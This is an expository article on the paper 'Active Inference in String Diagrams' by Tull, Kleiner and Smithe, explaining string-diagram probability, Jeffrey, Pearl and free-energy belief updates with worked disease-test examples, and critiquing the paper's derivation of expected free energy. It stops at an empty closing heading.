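# "Active Inference in String Diagrams" by Tull, Kleiner and Smithe: predictive processing and free energy in category theory

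## What is the paper, and how are its diagrams read?

Predictive processing is a theory from cognitive science in which the mind predicts its sensory input from an internal model of the world and corrects the model when the predictions fail. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, contrasts it with an older picture of learning, in which a teacher pours knowledge into a student's brain through a funnel. The internal model, or generative model, links hidden states to observations. Hidden states are things the agent cannot observe directly, such as which objects are in front of it. These states cause observations, such as a pattern of light on the retina. Perception uses the model in reverse, to infer from the pattern which objects probably produced it.

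The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed active inference, which brings action into the same scheme. The agent's possible courses of action, called policies, become another hidden variable in the model, and the agent works out which policy would probably lead to the observations it wants. Doing this exactly takes far too much computation in any realistic model, so in the theory the agent approximates the answer by looking for the beliefs that minimise a score called free energy. Proponents apply the idea at every scale from a single neuron to a whole organism.

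### The authors and their complaint

In *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, Tull, Kleiner and Smithe (2023) restated both theories in a graphical notation from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. They objected that several parts of active inference looked ad hoc. In a short version of the paper, they wrote that these parts did not simply follow from applying the definitions to a given generative model.

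Some of the difficulty comes from the notation. Researchers in the field usually draw a generative model as a graph, with arrows running from causes to effects, but calculate updates and free energy separately with formulas. Lorenz and Tull (2023), in *Causal models in string diagrams*, describe the same split in the study of causation, where the graph and the probabilities are separate objects and one has to track how each constrains the other. A string diagram is both a picture and a formula, so one can calculate by redrawing it.

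Each author had already worked on part of this subject. In 2020, Sean Tull, of the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and Johannes Kleiner, of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, gave a mathematical treatment of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Tull and his Quantinuum colleague Robin Lorenz put causal models into string diagrams a few months before the active inference paper, which takes most of its machinery from their work. Toby St Clere Smithe, of VERSES Research, came from computational neuroscience. In his lecture slides *Compositional Active Inference*, Smithe (2021) recalls being dissatisfied with that field's mathematics because it did not explain well how models "plug together". In response, he wrote a series of papers on how Bayesian inference composes, which use heavier category theory than the joint paper does.

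The paper has stayed a preprint. Tull, Kleiner and Smithe posted its 41 pages on arXiv in August 2023 and had an extended abstract at the Applied Category Theory conference that year. The University of Bamberg's repository entry, dated December 2025, still lists it as a preprint. Neither dblp's *Sean Tull*, a publication list last updated in January 2025, nor the MaRDI portal's *Johannes Kleiner* gives a journal for it. The MaRDI list is incomplete, but it runs to March 2026 and names journals for several of Kleiner's other papers.

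### Wires, boxes and tables

One reads these diagrams from the bottom up. A wire stands for a variable with a set of possible values. A box stands for a process, with inputs entering at the bottom and outputs leaving at the top. The notation works in many mathematical settings, but the paper mainly uses finite tables of non-negative numbers, which are enough to follow it. In this setting, a box f from X to Y is a table with one entry, f(y | x), for each pair of input value x and output value y.

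In an example from Jacobs, a disease affects 5% of a population. A test for it comes out positive for 90% of ill people and 40% of healthy people. Health is the hidden variable S and the test result is the observation O. The test is a box from S to O with four entries, 0.9 and 0.1 for the ill and 0.4 and 0.6 for the healthy.

The prevalence is also a box, but it has no input because nothing in the example determines it. Category theorists call a box without inputs a state. The term is confusing here because a hidden state is one value of a variable, while a category theorist's state is a table with an entry for each value. If the entries add up to 1, the table is a probability distribution, and "distribution" is the clearer word. In the example, the prior distribution is 0.05 for ill and 0.95 for healthy.

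To join two boxes in sequence, one plugs the output wire of the lower box into the input of the upper one. In tables, this means multiplying the entries and summing over the variable in the middle:

(g after f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) · f(y | x)

Plugging the prior into the test leaves a single output wire, the test result, with the two values of S summed away:

P(positive) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.045 + 0.38 = 0.425

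So the model predicts a positive result 42.5% of the time and a negative one 57.5% of the time. Most of the positives come from healthy people, because there are so many more of them.

Boxes side by side, with no wire between them, represent independent processes, and their entries multiply without any sum. For example, two copies of the whole prior-and-test diagram represent two unrelated patients, who both test positive with probability 0.425 × 0.425, or about 18%. Sliding a box up or down its wire, or crossing two wires and crossing them back, doesn't change the table, so equations that would take a line of algebra to state hold automatically in the drawing.

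### Copying, discarding and channels

Probability needs two more pieces, copying and discarding. The paper works in cd-categories, short for copy-discard categories, where every wire can split into two copies of itself or end. The rules for these pieces are intuitive. For example, swapping the two copies makes no difference, and discarding one of them leaves the plain wire.

Copying lets the disease appear in the output alongside the test result. The small circle marks the copy:

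```
      S           O
      |           |
      |       [ test ]
      |           |
      +-----o-----+
            |
        [ prior ]
```

This diagram stands for the joint distribution M(s, o) = test(o | s) · prior(s), which has four entries.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Healthy | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.425 | 0.575 | 1 |

Discarding a wire means summing over its values. Discarding the O wire leaves the row totals, which are the prior again, and discarding the S wire leaves the column totals, which are the predictions.

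Copying the prior gives two wires that always carry the same value, which is "ill" with probability 0.05 and "healthy" with probability 0.95. Two separate prior boxes side by side represent independent draws, as for two strangers, who are both ill with probability 0.0025. The two diagrams are equal only when the distribution puts all its weight on one value, as with a definite test result. "Active Inference in String Diagrams" calls such a distribution sharp.

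A channel is a box for which discarding the output is the same as discarding the input. In a table, this means that the entries for each input add up to 1, as they do for the test (0.9 + 0.1 and 0.4 + 0.6). A channel is therefore an ordinary table of conditional probabilities. The diagrams also allow other tables, because these arise partway through calculations. For example, the entries in the "Positive" column above are 0.045 and 0.38, which sum to 0.425, so the column is not yet a probability distribution.

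An effect, which is a box with an input and no output, can pick out that column in a diagram. It assigns a number to each value of its wire, and placing it on top of a distribution gives the average of those numbers. The effect for "positive" assigns 1 to a positive result and 0 to a negative one. A cap joins two wires of the same type and has the value 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. It can turn any distribution upside down into an effect, so that an observation can be attached to the top of a model.

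What remains is to rescale the column so that it sums to 1. Lorenz and Tull draw this as a dashed box around part of a diagram and call it normalisation:

norm(f)(y | x) = f(y | x) / Σ_y′ f(y′ | x)

Jacobs illustrates normalisation with a pump that pushes one litre a second through three pipes, which carry a half, a third and a sixth of the flow. Suppose the middle pipe is blocked and the pump keeps the same rate. The two open pipes had carried two thirds of the flow between them, so the flow through each grows by half, to three quarters and one quarter of a litre a second. If every pipe were blocked, there would be no flow to rescale. In the diagrams, the normalised table is zero for an input with nothing to rescale, which is why a dashed box may give only a "partial" channel. Lorenz and Tull prove that a cd-category has at most one normalisation satisfying their axioms, so the dashed box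 is not an arbitrary addition. However, where the box is drawn matters when an observation is uncertain.

### From Bayesian networks to open models

The test example has one cause and one effect. Larger models usually come as Bayesian networks, which are graphs without cycles whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Each variable also has a table of its conditional probabilities given its parents. To turn a network into a string diagram, one gives each variable a box with one output wire and an input wire for each parent. One then copies the output to every child, with an extra copy running to the top of the page if the variable is observed. Lorenz and Tull call the result a network diagram and show that such diagrams correspond one-to-one with the graphs.

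Their introductory case concerns smoking (S), tar in the lungs (T), lung cancer (L) and a genetic condition (B) that may contribute both to smoking and to cancer. Nobody observes B. In the diagram, B has a box with no input, and its wire splits between the box for S and the box for L. The S wire splits between the top of the page and the box for T. The T wire splits likewise, with one copy going into the box for L. Reading off the tables gives

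P(S, T, L) = Σ_B P(L | T, B) · P(T | S) · P(S | B) · P(B)

The formula sums over B because the B wire does not reach the top of the diagram. Unlike a graph alone, the diagram contains this formula.

Lorenz and Tull define a causal model as a network diagram together with a channel for each box. Tull, Kleiner and Smithe define a generative model in the same words, changing only the name. They distinguish the two by interpretation. A generative model belongs to an agent and encodes the agent's beliefs about causes, and the process that actually produces the observations may be quite different.

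The causal reading adds something that the joint distribution lacks. A diagram drawn the other way up, with a box for the test result at the bottom and the disease depending on it, would give the same four numbers in the disease table. Suppose a clerk falsifies the records so that every result is positive. In a causal model, one represents this by replacing the test box with a fixed value, and the prevalence stays at 5%, as it should. In the upside-down diagram, the same intervention would raise the prevalence to about 10.6%, the disease rate among people who test positive. Lorenz and Tull develop this kind of intervention at length. The active inference paper leaves it for future work, so its link to causation is so far little more than identical definitions.

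An open model is a network diagram with input wires left open at the bottom. For example, the test without its prior takes health as input and gives the result as output, but doesn't specify how common the disease is. With a prevalence of 5%, it predicts 42.5% positives; with 20%, it predicts 50%. An open model can also have hidden variables. If the input i is the clinic a patient attends, the prevalence σ and the accuracy c of the test may both depend on it. The model is then M(s, o | i) = c(o | i, s) · σ(s | i), which is an ordinary closed model for each clinic. Lorenz and Tull show that joining open models, end to end or side by side, always yields another open model. "Active Inference in String Diagrams" relies on this result to build large models out of small ones.

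Most published work on active inference uses a model that unrolls over time, and its diagram needs no new parts. D is a distribution over the first hidden state, a channel B leads from each hidden state to the next, and a channel A leads from each hidden state to the observation at that time. A separate wire P carries the policy and is copied into every B box, because the agent's actions affect how the world changes. The prior on P is labelled E and called habits. Since P is a wire like any other, the agent can infer its own policy the same way it would infer a disease from a test.

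### Surprise, entropy and divergence

Free energy needs three quantities from information theory, here with natural logarithms. The surprise of a value x under a distribution σ is large when σ gives x a low probability:

S(σ)(x) = −log σ(x)

In the example a positive test has surprise −log 0.425 ≈ 0.856, and a negative one, being likelier, has 0.553. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution under itself, and so measures how uncertain it is:

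H(ω) = −Σ_x ω(x) · log ω(x)

For the predicted test result it is about 0.682, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra average surprise from expecting σ when the values really follow ω:

D(ω, σ) = Σ_x ω(x) · log(ω(x) / σ(x))

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If results in fact split evenly between positive and negative, the divergence from the model's prediction is about 0.0114. (Jacobs reports 0.0164 for this pair, which is the same quantity with logarithms to base 2.)

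These logarithms are hard to fit into the diagrams. In the extended abstract, Tull and colleagues describe an account "entirely in terms of string diagrams", but surprise is not a box in their category because it becomes infinite when a probability is zero, and the tables hold only finite numbers. In the full paper, they define free energy with ordinary probability formulas and only afterwards add a special box for logarithms, whose formal meaning they leave to later work.

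## How does the modelled agent update its beliefs on uncertain evidence?

If the disease test gives a clear positive, Bayes' rule determines how much the agent should raise its belief that the patient is ill. For cases where the result is uncertain, Tull and colleagues describe two established rules and add one of their own. In the disease example, their rule lowers the agent's belief that the patient is ill, while both established rules raise it.

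### A clear result

The agent's model M has two output wires, S for the hidden state and O for the observation. To get an update rule from it, one bends the O wire round with a cap so that it enters from below, then draws a normalisation box around the whole diagram. The new box takes an observation as input and gives a distribution over hidden states as output. Tull and colleagues call it the Bayesian inverse of the model. In tables it is Bayes' rule:

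M(s | o) = M(s, o) / Σ_s′ M(s′, o)

In the disease example, the probability of illness is 10.6% after a positive result, as before, and 0.005 / 0.575, or 0.9%, after a negative one.

Feeding the model's predicted results into the inverse, while keeping a copy of each result, gives back the joint distribution M. This equation, the diagram version of P(s, o) = P(s | o) · P(o), defines a conditional in a cd-category. It does not determine the inverse for results to which the model assigns zero probability. Elena Di Lavore and Mario Román allowed any values there, but Tull and colleagues set them to zero because an arbitrary choice could affect an update on uncertain evidence.

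### Where to put a doubtful one

Suppose the test strip is smudged, so that the agent has only a soft observation w, which is two-thirds positive and one-third negative. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, compared two rules for such cases, one associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the other with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In string diagrams the rules use the same pieces and differ only in whether w sits outside or inside the normalisation box, drawn here with dots:

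```
     Jeffrey                        Pearl

        S                             S
        |                             |
  . . . | . . . . . .           . . . | . . . . .
  .     |   +---+   .           .     | [ w ]   .
  .     |   |   |   .           .     |   |     .
  .   [   M   ] |   .           .   [   M   ]   .
  . . . . . . . | . .           . . . . . . . . .
                |
              [ w ]
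```

In a Jeffrey update, the agent works out the posterior for each possible result and then averages the posteriors:

M_J(s) = Σ_o w(o) · M(s | o)

For illness this is 2/3 × 0.1059 + 1/3 × 0.0087 = 0.0735, or 7.3%. In a Pearl update, the agent averages the columns of the joint table first and normalises once at the end:

M_P(s) = Σ_o w(o) · M(s, o) / Σ_s′,o w(o) · M(s′, o)

The averaged entry for illness is 2/3 × 0.045 + 1/3 × 0.005 = 0.0317, and for health it is 2/3 × 0.38 + 1/3 × 0.57 = 0.4433. They sum to 0.475, so the belief in illness is 0.0317 / 0.475, or 6.7%. (The Jeffrey figure is also in Jacobs's 2024 paper. The other calculations with this observation are new here.)

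The gap is small, but the rules are for different readings of the smudge. Jeffrey's rule suits a technician who has considered everything, including how common positives are, and concludes that this strip is positive with probability two-thirds. If the technician reports only that such a smudge is twice as likely on a positive strip as on a negative one, Pearl's rule is the better fit. The agent must then combine that report with its own expectation of 42.5% positives, which makes it about 60% sure that the strip is positive. Applying Jeffrey's rule with that 60% gives the same 6.7% as Pearl's rule.

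The two rules therefore treat different observations as uninformative. An even split between positive and negative changes nothing under Pearl's rule, because it favours neither result. Under Jeffrey's rule, the uninformative observation is the model's own prediction, 42.5% positive, so an even split raises the belief in illness to 5.7%.

In *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025) work through a similar "unclear test". A third of people are ill, the test catches 75% of them and clears 50% of the healthy, and the reading means positive three times out of four. Pearl's rule gives a probability of illness of 5/13 (38.5%), and Jeffrey's gives 13/35 (37.1%). They suggest that the two numbers are arguably answers to different questions.

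When an observation is sharp, only one result has any weight, so there is nothing to average and both rules reduce to Bayes' rule. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025), which treats both updates in string diagrams, contains a proof.

### Variational free energy

To normalise, the agent has to sum over every hidden state, which is hopeless in a large model. Variational free energy gives it a way round the sum. For a sharp observation o and a trial belief q about the hidden state, the definition comes to

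F(q) = Σ_s q(s) · log(q(s) / M(s, o))

This uses entries of the joint table and never their total. Since M(s, o) = M(s | o) · M(o), it splits into two parts:

F(q) = D(q, M(· | o)) − log M(o)

The first part is the KL divergence from the trial belief q to the true posterior, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The second is the surprise of the observation, which does not depend on q. F is therefore lowest when q is the Bayesian posterior, where it equals the surprise.

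For a clear positive test, an agent that keeps its 5% prior has a free energy of about 0.876. Raising the belief to 10.6% lowers its free energy to 0.856, which is the surprise of a positive result. Raising the belief too far, to 50%, gives a free energy of 1.341.

In realistic models the agent searches only a manageable family of beliefs, so it finds an approximate posterior. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) models the brain as using a "mean field" approximation, which treats hidden variables as if they were independent. It also describes the link to machine learning, where researchers maximise negative free energy, which they call the "evidence lower bound".

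### Minimising free energy on a soft observation

The active inference literature typically defines free energy for sharp observations only. Tull and colleagues extend it to a soft observation by averaging over the possible results:

F(q) = Σ_o w(o) · D(q, M(· | o)) − Σ_o w(o) · log M(o)

Again only the first term depends on q. Written out, it is

Σ_s q(s) · [log q(s) − Σ_o w(o) · log M(s | o)]

The sum of logarithms inside the bracket is the logarithm of a product, g(s) = Π_o M(s | o)^w(o). This is a weighted geometric mean of the posteriors, where Jeffrey's rule takes the arithmetic mean. Let K be the total of g over all hidden states. The term then equals D(q, g/K) − log K, which is smallest when q = g/K. That gives the VFE update:

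M_F(s) = g(s) / K

For the smudged strip, g is 0.1059^(2/3) × 0.0087^(1/3) = 0.0460 for illness and 0.8941^(2/3) × 0.9913^(1/3) = 0.9254 for health. Dividing 0.0460 by the total of 0.9714 gives a 4.7% probability of illness, which is below the prior. The predicted positives in the table below are for a further test, given the updated belief.

| | Belief in illness | Predicted positives | Divergence from observation to prediction | Free energy |
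|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5.0% | 42.5% | 0.118 | 0.7840 |
| Jeffrey | 7.3% | 43.7% | 0.107 | 0.7904 |
| Pearl | 6.7% | 43.3% | 0.110 | 0.7876 |
| VFE | 4.7% | 42.4% | 0.120 | 0.7839 |

The VFE belief falls because a negative result is much stronger evidence than a positive one. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a negative result divides them by 6. The VFE update combines these factors in a weighted geometric mean, 2.25^(2/3) × (1/6)^(1/3) ≈ 0.945, so the odds shrink slightly. The update raises the belief only if the observation is more than about 69% positive.

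Because the VFE update uses a geometric mean, it also gives a hypothesis zero probability if any possible result would rule it out. Suppose the test never missed an ill patient, so that a negative would rule out illness. If a smudged result was 99% positive, Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules would both put the probability of illness at about 11.5%, but the VFE update would put it at zero.

The agent behaves this way because the definition of free energy places q and w side by side, which makes them independent. The agent must therefore choose one belief about the patient's health for both possible results, and a belief that fits one of them very badly has high free energy. If the agent could instead hold a different belief for each result, and looked for the joint distribution closest to M in which positives have probability two-thirds, its overall belief about the patient's health would be the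 Jeffrey update.

Tull and colleagues connect the two rules with an inequality. The average divergence that the VFE update minimises is never less than the divergence from q to the Jeffrey update. (They attribute this to the concavity of KL divergence, which is in fact convex, but the inequality is correct and Jacobs gives a sound proof.) One can therefore see the VFE update as an approximation to Jeffrey's, though a poor one in this example.

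### Jacobs's reply

In May 2024, Jacobs concluded that Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules both outperform the VFE update. His main complaint is that the VFE update can fail at error correction, the point of predictive processing. He measures the error as the divergence from the observation to the model's prediction. Jeffrey's rule never increases this divergence, but the VFE update can. With the smudged strip, the divergence rises from 0.118 to 0.120 under the VFE update and falls to 0.107 under Jeffrey's rule.

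Jacobs's own counterexample is one positive and one negative test. The VFE update lowers the belief in illness from 5% to 3.1%, so the agent expects even fewer positives than before, although it has just seen more positives than it expected. The divergence rises from 0.011 to 0.014. Jacobs then tried every combination of one to ten positives with one to ten negatives, and reports that the divergence grew in 37 of the 100 cases. This count seems too low, because the VFE update moves the belief in the wrong direction whenever the share of positives is between 42.5% and about 69%, and 45 of the combinations fall in that range.

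Tull and colleagues designed the rule to minimise free energy, and it does. Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules fail by that standard, since the table shows that both leave the agent with a higher free energy than if it had ignored the test. The objection is therefore to using free energy to score a soft observation. It is a reasonable objection because people usually justify minimising free energy as a way to reduce prediction error. It doesn't apply to sharp observations, where all the rules agree.

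Jacobs and Tull and colleagues use the name "Pearl" for different update rules. In his 2024 paper, Jacobs treats the evidence as three separate tests, two positive and one negative, and his Pearl rule multiplies their likelihoods as if all three were done on one person. This gives 4.3%, while the rule that Tull and colleagues call Pearl's gives 6.7%. A version of Jacobs's approach, with evidence as a collection of items that can repeat, appears in Jacobs and Stein (2023), *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*.

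The VFE update is a weaker form of this three-test rule. The three tests together multiply the odds of illness by 2.25 × 2.25 / 6, or about 0.844, and the VFE factor of 0.945 is the cube root of that. The agent updates as though it had seen all three results but gave them the combined weight of a single test. Jacobs proves that his own version of Pearl's rule, which is not the one in the diagrams, raises the likelihood of all the tests on one person more than the VFE update does.

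### Does Jeffrey's rule minimise the error?

Tull and colleagues overstate the case when they remark that Jeffrey updating "minimises" the divergence from the observation to the updated prediction. An agent that assigns probability p to illness predicts a positive result with probability 0.4 + 0.5p. This matches the observed two-thirds when p is about 53%, which makes the divergence zero. Jeffrey's rule gives a p of only 7.3%, so the divergence remains above its minimum.

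Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proved the weaker statement, that Jeffrey's rule lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged, provided that the model gives every observation some probability. His proof required substantial linear algebra. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025) gave a shorter proof in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*. Despite the paper's title, their theorem is also about reducing the divergence, not minimizing it.

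They also show what repetition does. A Jeffrey update is one step of expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method that feeds each posterior back in as the next prior. In the disease example the belief goes from 5% to 7.3%, then 10.5%, then 14.6%, and eventually approaches 53%. That is a sensible way to estimate how common a disease is from a large sample in which two-thirds test positive. For one patient with one smudged strip it would be absurd, because the agent would be counting the same evidence over and over until the prior no longer mattered. It is just as well that Jeffrey's rule does not minimise the divergence. (There is an exception where the stronger word is accurate. If each hidden state fixes the observation completely, one Jeffrey update makes the prediction match.)

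In the same remark, Pearl updating is said to "maximize" the expected value of w, meaning the average weight that w gives to the predicted results. This is also too strong. Pearl's rule raises that value from 0.475 to 0.478, but Jeffrey's raises it to 0.479, and certainty of illness would give 0.633. The theorem in Jacobs's 2021 paper is that Pearl's rule never lowers the expected value. Jacobs also constructed a case with three possible observations in which Pearl's rule increases the divergence and Jeffrey's reduces the expected value.

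### Which rule, if any, do brains use?

Tull and colleagues leave open how the agent updates its beliefs on uncertain evidence. They suggest that Jeffrey's rule may suit perception, where an observation is naturally a distribution, and that Pearl's rule may suit planning if one treats preferences as values attached to outcomes.

Jacobs leans towards Jeffrey's rule because predictive processing is about reducing error and because people, like Jeffrey's rule, are sensitive to the order in which they receive information. Under Jeffrey's rule, the belief in illness ends at 15.1% if the smudged strip comes before a clear positive, and at 14.7% if it comes after. Pearl's rule gives 13.8% either way, and Jacobs notes that order makes no difference to the VFE update either. People's sensitivity to order is weak evidence for Jeffrey's rule, since memory or attention could also produce order effects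 in a mind that used some other rule. Jacobs also mentions, in favour of Pearl's rule, that all the updates happen in one mind, much like repeated tests on one patient.

In *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, Zhao and Osherson (2010) asked people to estimate probabilities in Jeffrey's example of an object seen by candlelight and in two other scenarios. The answers roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle, but the judgements people report may have little to do with how the brain processes sensory input. Jacobs considered it an open question whether neuroscientists could tell the rules apart. The disease example suggests one possible test, because when the observation is between 50% and 69% positive, the VFE update moves the belief in the opposite direction from the other two updates.

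Recent work has not settled the matter. Di Lavore and colleagues clarified in 2025 how the two established rules arise from normalising at different points, but their result is about probability, not brains. *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026) addresses how the brain might carry out such inference, but it defines free energy for a single given sensory input, a setting in which all three rules give the same answer.

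## Does the paper derive active inference's rule for choosing actions?

In active inference, an agent decides what to do by inferring its own policy. The usual rule weights each policy by a habit, a variational free energy F and an expected free energy G. Tull and colleagues give a diagrammatic derivation of this rule, which they argue is the most transparent account of it so far. The derivation is sound until it introduces G. That step fails in general because G rewards the agent for gaining information, and exact updating does not.

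### Inferring one's own policy

In the planning model, a policy π affects the present hidden state, which produces the current observation o. The policy and the present state affect a future hidden state, which produces a future observation o′. The agent's habits E are a prior distribution over policies, and its preferences C are a distribution over future observations that gives the most weight to the ones it wants.

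To plan, the agent updates E on o and C together. Tull and colleagues describe the agent as asking which policy it is following, given what it has observed and that it will get what it prefers. The result is a distribution over policies, from which the agent can draw one to carry out.

Preferences usually allow more than one outcome, so C is soft and the choice of update rule matters. Tull and colleagues use Pearl's rule, with C inside the normalisation box, and leave Jeffrey's rule for later work. By sliding boxes out of the normalisation, they split the exact plan into three factors:

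plan(π) ∝ E(π) · P(o | π) · Σ_o′ C(o′) · P(o′ | π, o)

These are the habit, the probability of the current observation under the policy, and the expected value of C once the agent has taken o into account. Dividing by the total over all policies gives the plan. (If o is soft, the second factor is the average weight that o gives to the predicted observations.)

Suppose a commuter has set off absent-mindedly and isn't sure which road she is on. She takes the coast road on 80% of days and the hill road on 20%. She sees a bridge, which has probability 0.3 on the coast road and 0.9 on the hill road. Her preferences C are 0.9 for arriving on time and 0.1 for arriving late. The coast road gets her there on time half the time and the hill road seven times in eight, so the expected values of C are 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12 for the coast road and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144 for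 the hill road. Dividing each by their sum gives a plan of 45% coast and 55% hill.

This is close to evidential decision theory, the subject of a 2023 paper by Di Lavore and Román that uses similar diagrams. In that theory, an agent takes the action with the highest expected value, given that the agent takes it. If C measures value, an evidential decision theorist would look only at the third factor and take the hill road for certain. The exact plan also depends on the agent's habits and what the agent seems to be doing already, and it spreads probability over the policies instead of picking the best one.

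Tull and colleagues call the exact plan completely intractable. For every policy, the agent has to sum over all present hidden states to update on o, then over all future states and observations to average C. A world described by just twenty yes-or-no features has about a million possible hidden states at each moment.

### Two replacements

The agent therefore replaces the second and third factors with free energies. The expected free energy of a policy is the sum of two terms:

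G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence from the predicted future observations to C. Ambiguity is the entropy of the observation given the hidden state, averaged over the states the agent expects. A policy therefore scores well (G is low) if its predicted observations match the preferences and if the observations depend reliably on the state of the world.

In the perception step, the agent finds a belief q about the present hidden state for each policy by minimising variational free energy, and puts exp(−F(π)) in place of the probability of o. In the prediction step, it runs q forward through the model to get predictions about the future, and puts exp(−G(π)) in place of the expected value of C. What remains is a small diagram, in which the dots again mark normalisation:

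```
          P
          |
  . . . . | . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
  .       |     [ e^-F ]    [ e^-G ]  .
  .       |         |           |     .
  .       +---------o-----------+     .
  .                 |                 .
  .               [ E ]               .
  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

Read as a formula, it is the standard rule:

plan(π) = softmax(log E(π) − F(π) − G(π))

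Softmax means exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so this is E(π) · exp(−F(π)) · exp(−G(π)), normalised.

The perception step is sound. It is exact when the observation is sharp and F is fully minimised, because F then equals the surprise of o and exp(−F) is the probability of o. If the agent stops short of the minimum, exp(−F) is too small. In the disease example, an agent that sees a positive test but keeps its 5% prior would get 0.416 instead of 0.425. A policy therefore loses some weight if its hidden states are hard to infer.

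The step is only approximate for a soft observation. With the smudged strip, exp(−F) is 0.457 and the exact figure is 0.475. The error is proportionally larger for individual hidden states. The entry for illness is 0.022 when it should be 0.032, so an agent that predicted the future from these numbers would start by underestimating the probability of illness.

### The lamp

Tull and colleagues justify the prediction step with a proposition that exp(−G) is at most the expected value of C, and approximately equal to it. The proof goes through a third quantity, the expected surprise of the preferences:

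S(π) = −Σ_o′ P(o′ | π) · log C(o′)

Tull, Kleiner and Smithe show that exp(−S) is at most the expected value of C, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one. They also show that G is at most S, so exp(−S) is at most exp(−G). These two bounds don't determine whether the expected value of C or exp(−G) is larger.

The gap between S and G is the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the future observation to shift its beliefs about the hidden state. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, single out this way of splitting G as perhaps the most important:

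G(π) = S(π) − information gain

In a simple example of the effect, an object is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the agent can turn on a lamp or stay in the dark. The agent sees where the object is if the lamp is on, but gets a random impression of left or right in the dark. Its habits and preferences are uniform, and its current observation is uninformative.

| | Lit | Dark |
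|---|---|---|
| Expected value of C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surprise of the preferences, S | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Information gain | 0.693 | 0 |
| Expected free energy, G | 0 | 0.693 |
| exp(−G) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exact plan | 50% | 50% |
| Plan by the formula | 67% | 33% |

The agent predicts "left" half the time under either policy, so the exact plan is indifferent between them. The formula makes the agent twice as likely to turn on the lamp. For the lit policy, exp(−G) is 1, which is double its supposed upper bound of 0.5. (The lamp and the commuter are new here, as are the calculations with them.)

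The error can be arbitrarily large. If the lamp showed which of ten equally likely places held the object, the formula would give turning it on a probability of 91%, while the exact plan would still give it 50%. Tull and colleagues concede in their outlook that more could be done to bound their approximations, including how an error in one part of a diagram affects the whole model. The lamp example shows that any such bound has to limit how much the information gain varies between policies, since a factor that is the same for every policy cancels in the normalisation. The derivation therefore supports the formula only where curiosity makes little difference to the plan, although curiosity is what proponents value most in G.

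Replacing the expected value of C with exp(−S) introduces a separate error. Suppose the commuter's delays are pure chance, so she learns nothing about hidden states from her arrival time and the information gain is zero. Then exp(−G) is 0.30 for the coast road and 0.68 for the hill road, where the exact values were 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the hill road in her plan rises from 55% to 63%, because averaging logarithms gives the unwanted outcome more influence. If she gave lateness no weight, G would be infinite for both roads, so she could not compare them with the formula, though she still could with the exact values.

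G also doesn't avoid the sums over the future, because calculating the risk requires the same predicted observations as averaging C directly. Logarithms do help over several time steps, since they turn products into sums. Millidge and colleagues show how G adds up step by step if one treats the steps as independent.

The exact plan's lack of curiosity is not obviously a fault. Information is often useful because the agent can act on it, and exact planning can account for that if a policy may depend on what the agent sees along the way. Suppose a reward is in one of two arms of a maze and a cue shows which. With preferences of 0.9 for finding the reward and 0.1 for missing it, guessing an arm has an expected value of 0.5, and checking the cue first has an expected value of 0.9. The exact plan then gives checking the cue a probability of 64%. In the lamp example, the agent can't use what it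 learns, but under the formula it still turns on the lamp.

### Where does expected free energy come from?

Researchers disagreed about the origin of G well before "Active Inference in String Diagrams". Tull and colleagues describe the standard account as treating G as part of the agent's prior over policies, because an agent expects to act in ways that minimise it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) still write in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* that planning emerges when one places priors over paths to minimise G. Tull and colleagues object that G is not straightforwardly a component of the generative model. The agent can calculate it only after inferring the present hidden states, which is odd for a prior. When they redraw a diagram from the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, they replace G with the habits E.

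Another common argument is that agents minimise free energy, so they must plan by minimising the free energy they expect in future. Millidge and colleagues reject this argument. They extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way, and find that the result, which they call the free energy of the future, differs from G by exactly the information gain. They conclude that exploration does not follow from minimising free energy into the future, and even that their extension discourages it. In the lamp example, if one builds the extension from C and the agent's own posteriors, it is 0.693 for both policies, so it neither encourages nor discourages exploration, which agrees with the exact plan. Millidge and colleagues find no basis for the information gain in free energy itself, so they propose a different objective, the divergence between the futures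 an agent predicts and the futures it desires.

Friston and his collaborators also have a derivation from physics. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out its assumptions. The system and its surroundings follow a random process that settles into a steady pattern, and a boundary of sensory and active states separates the inside from the outside. The internal and active states then tend to move towards less surprising conditions. De Vries acknowledges that reading the internal states as beliefs is an interpretation that the dynamics do not require. The derivation of G also assumes that the agent is "precise", meaning that it responds almost deterministically to its senses, so that any remaining uncertainty is about the environment. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) gives the path-based version of G, which has the same two parts, an expected cost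 and an expected information gain.

If this derivation is right, it explains why a certain kind of system would seem to be curious. But it does not repair the diagrammatic proof, which starts from Bayesian updating of an agent's model and makes no such assumptions about physics.

### Adding curiosity as a prior

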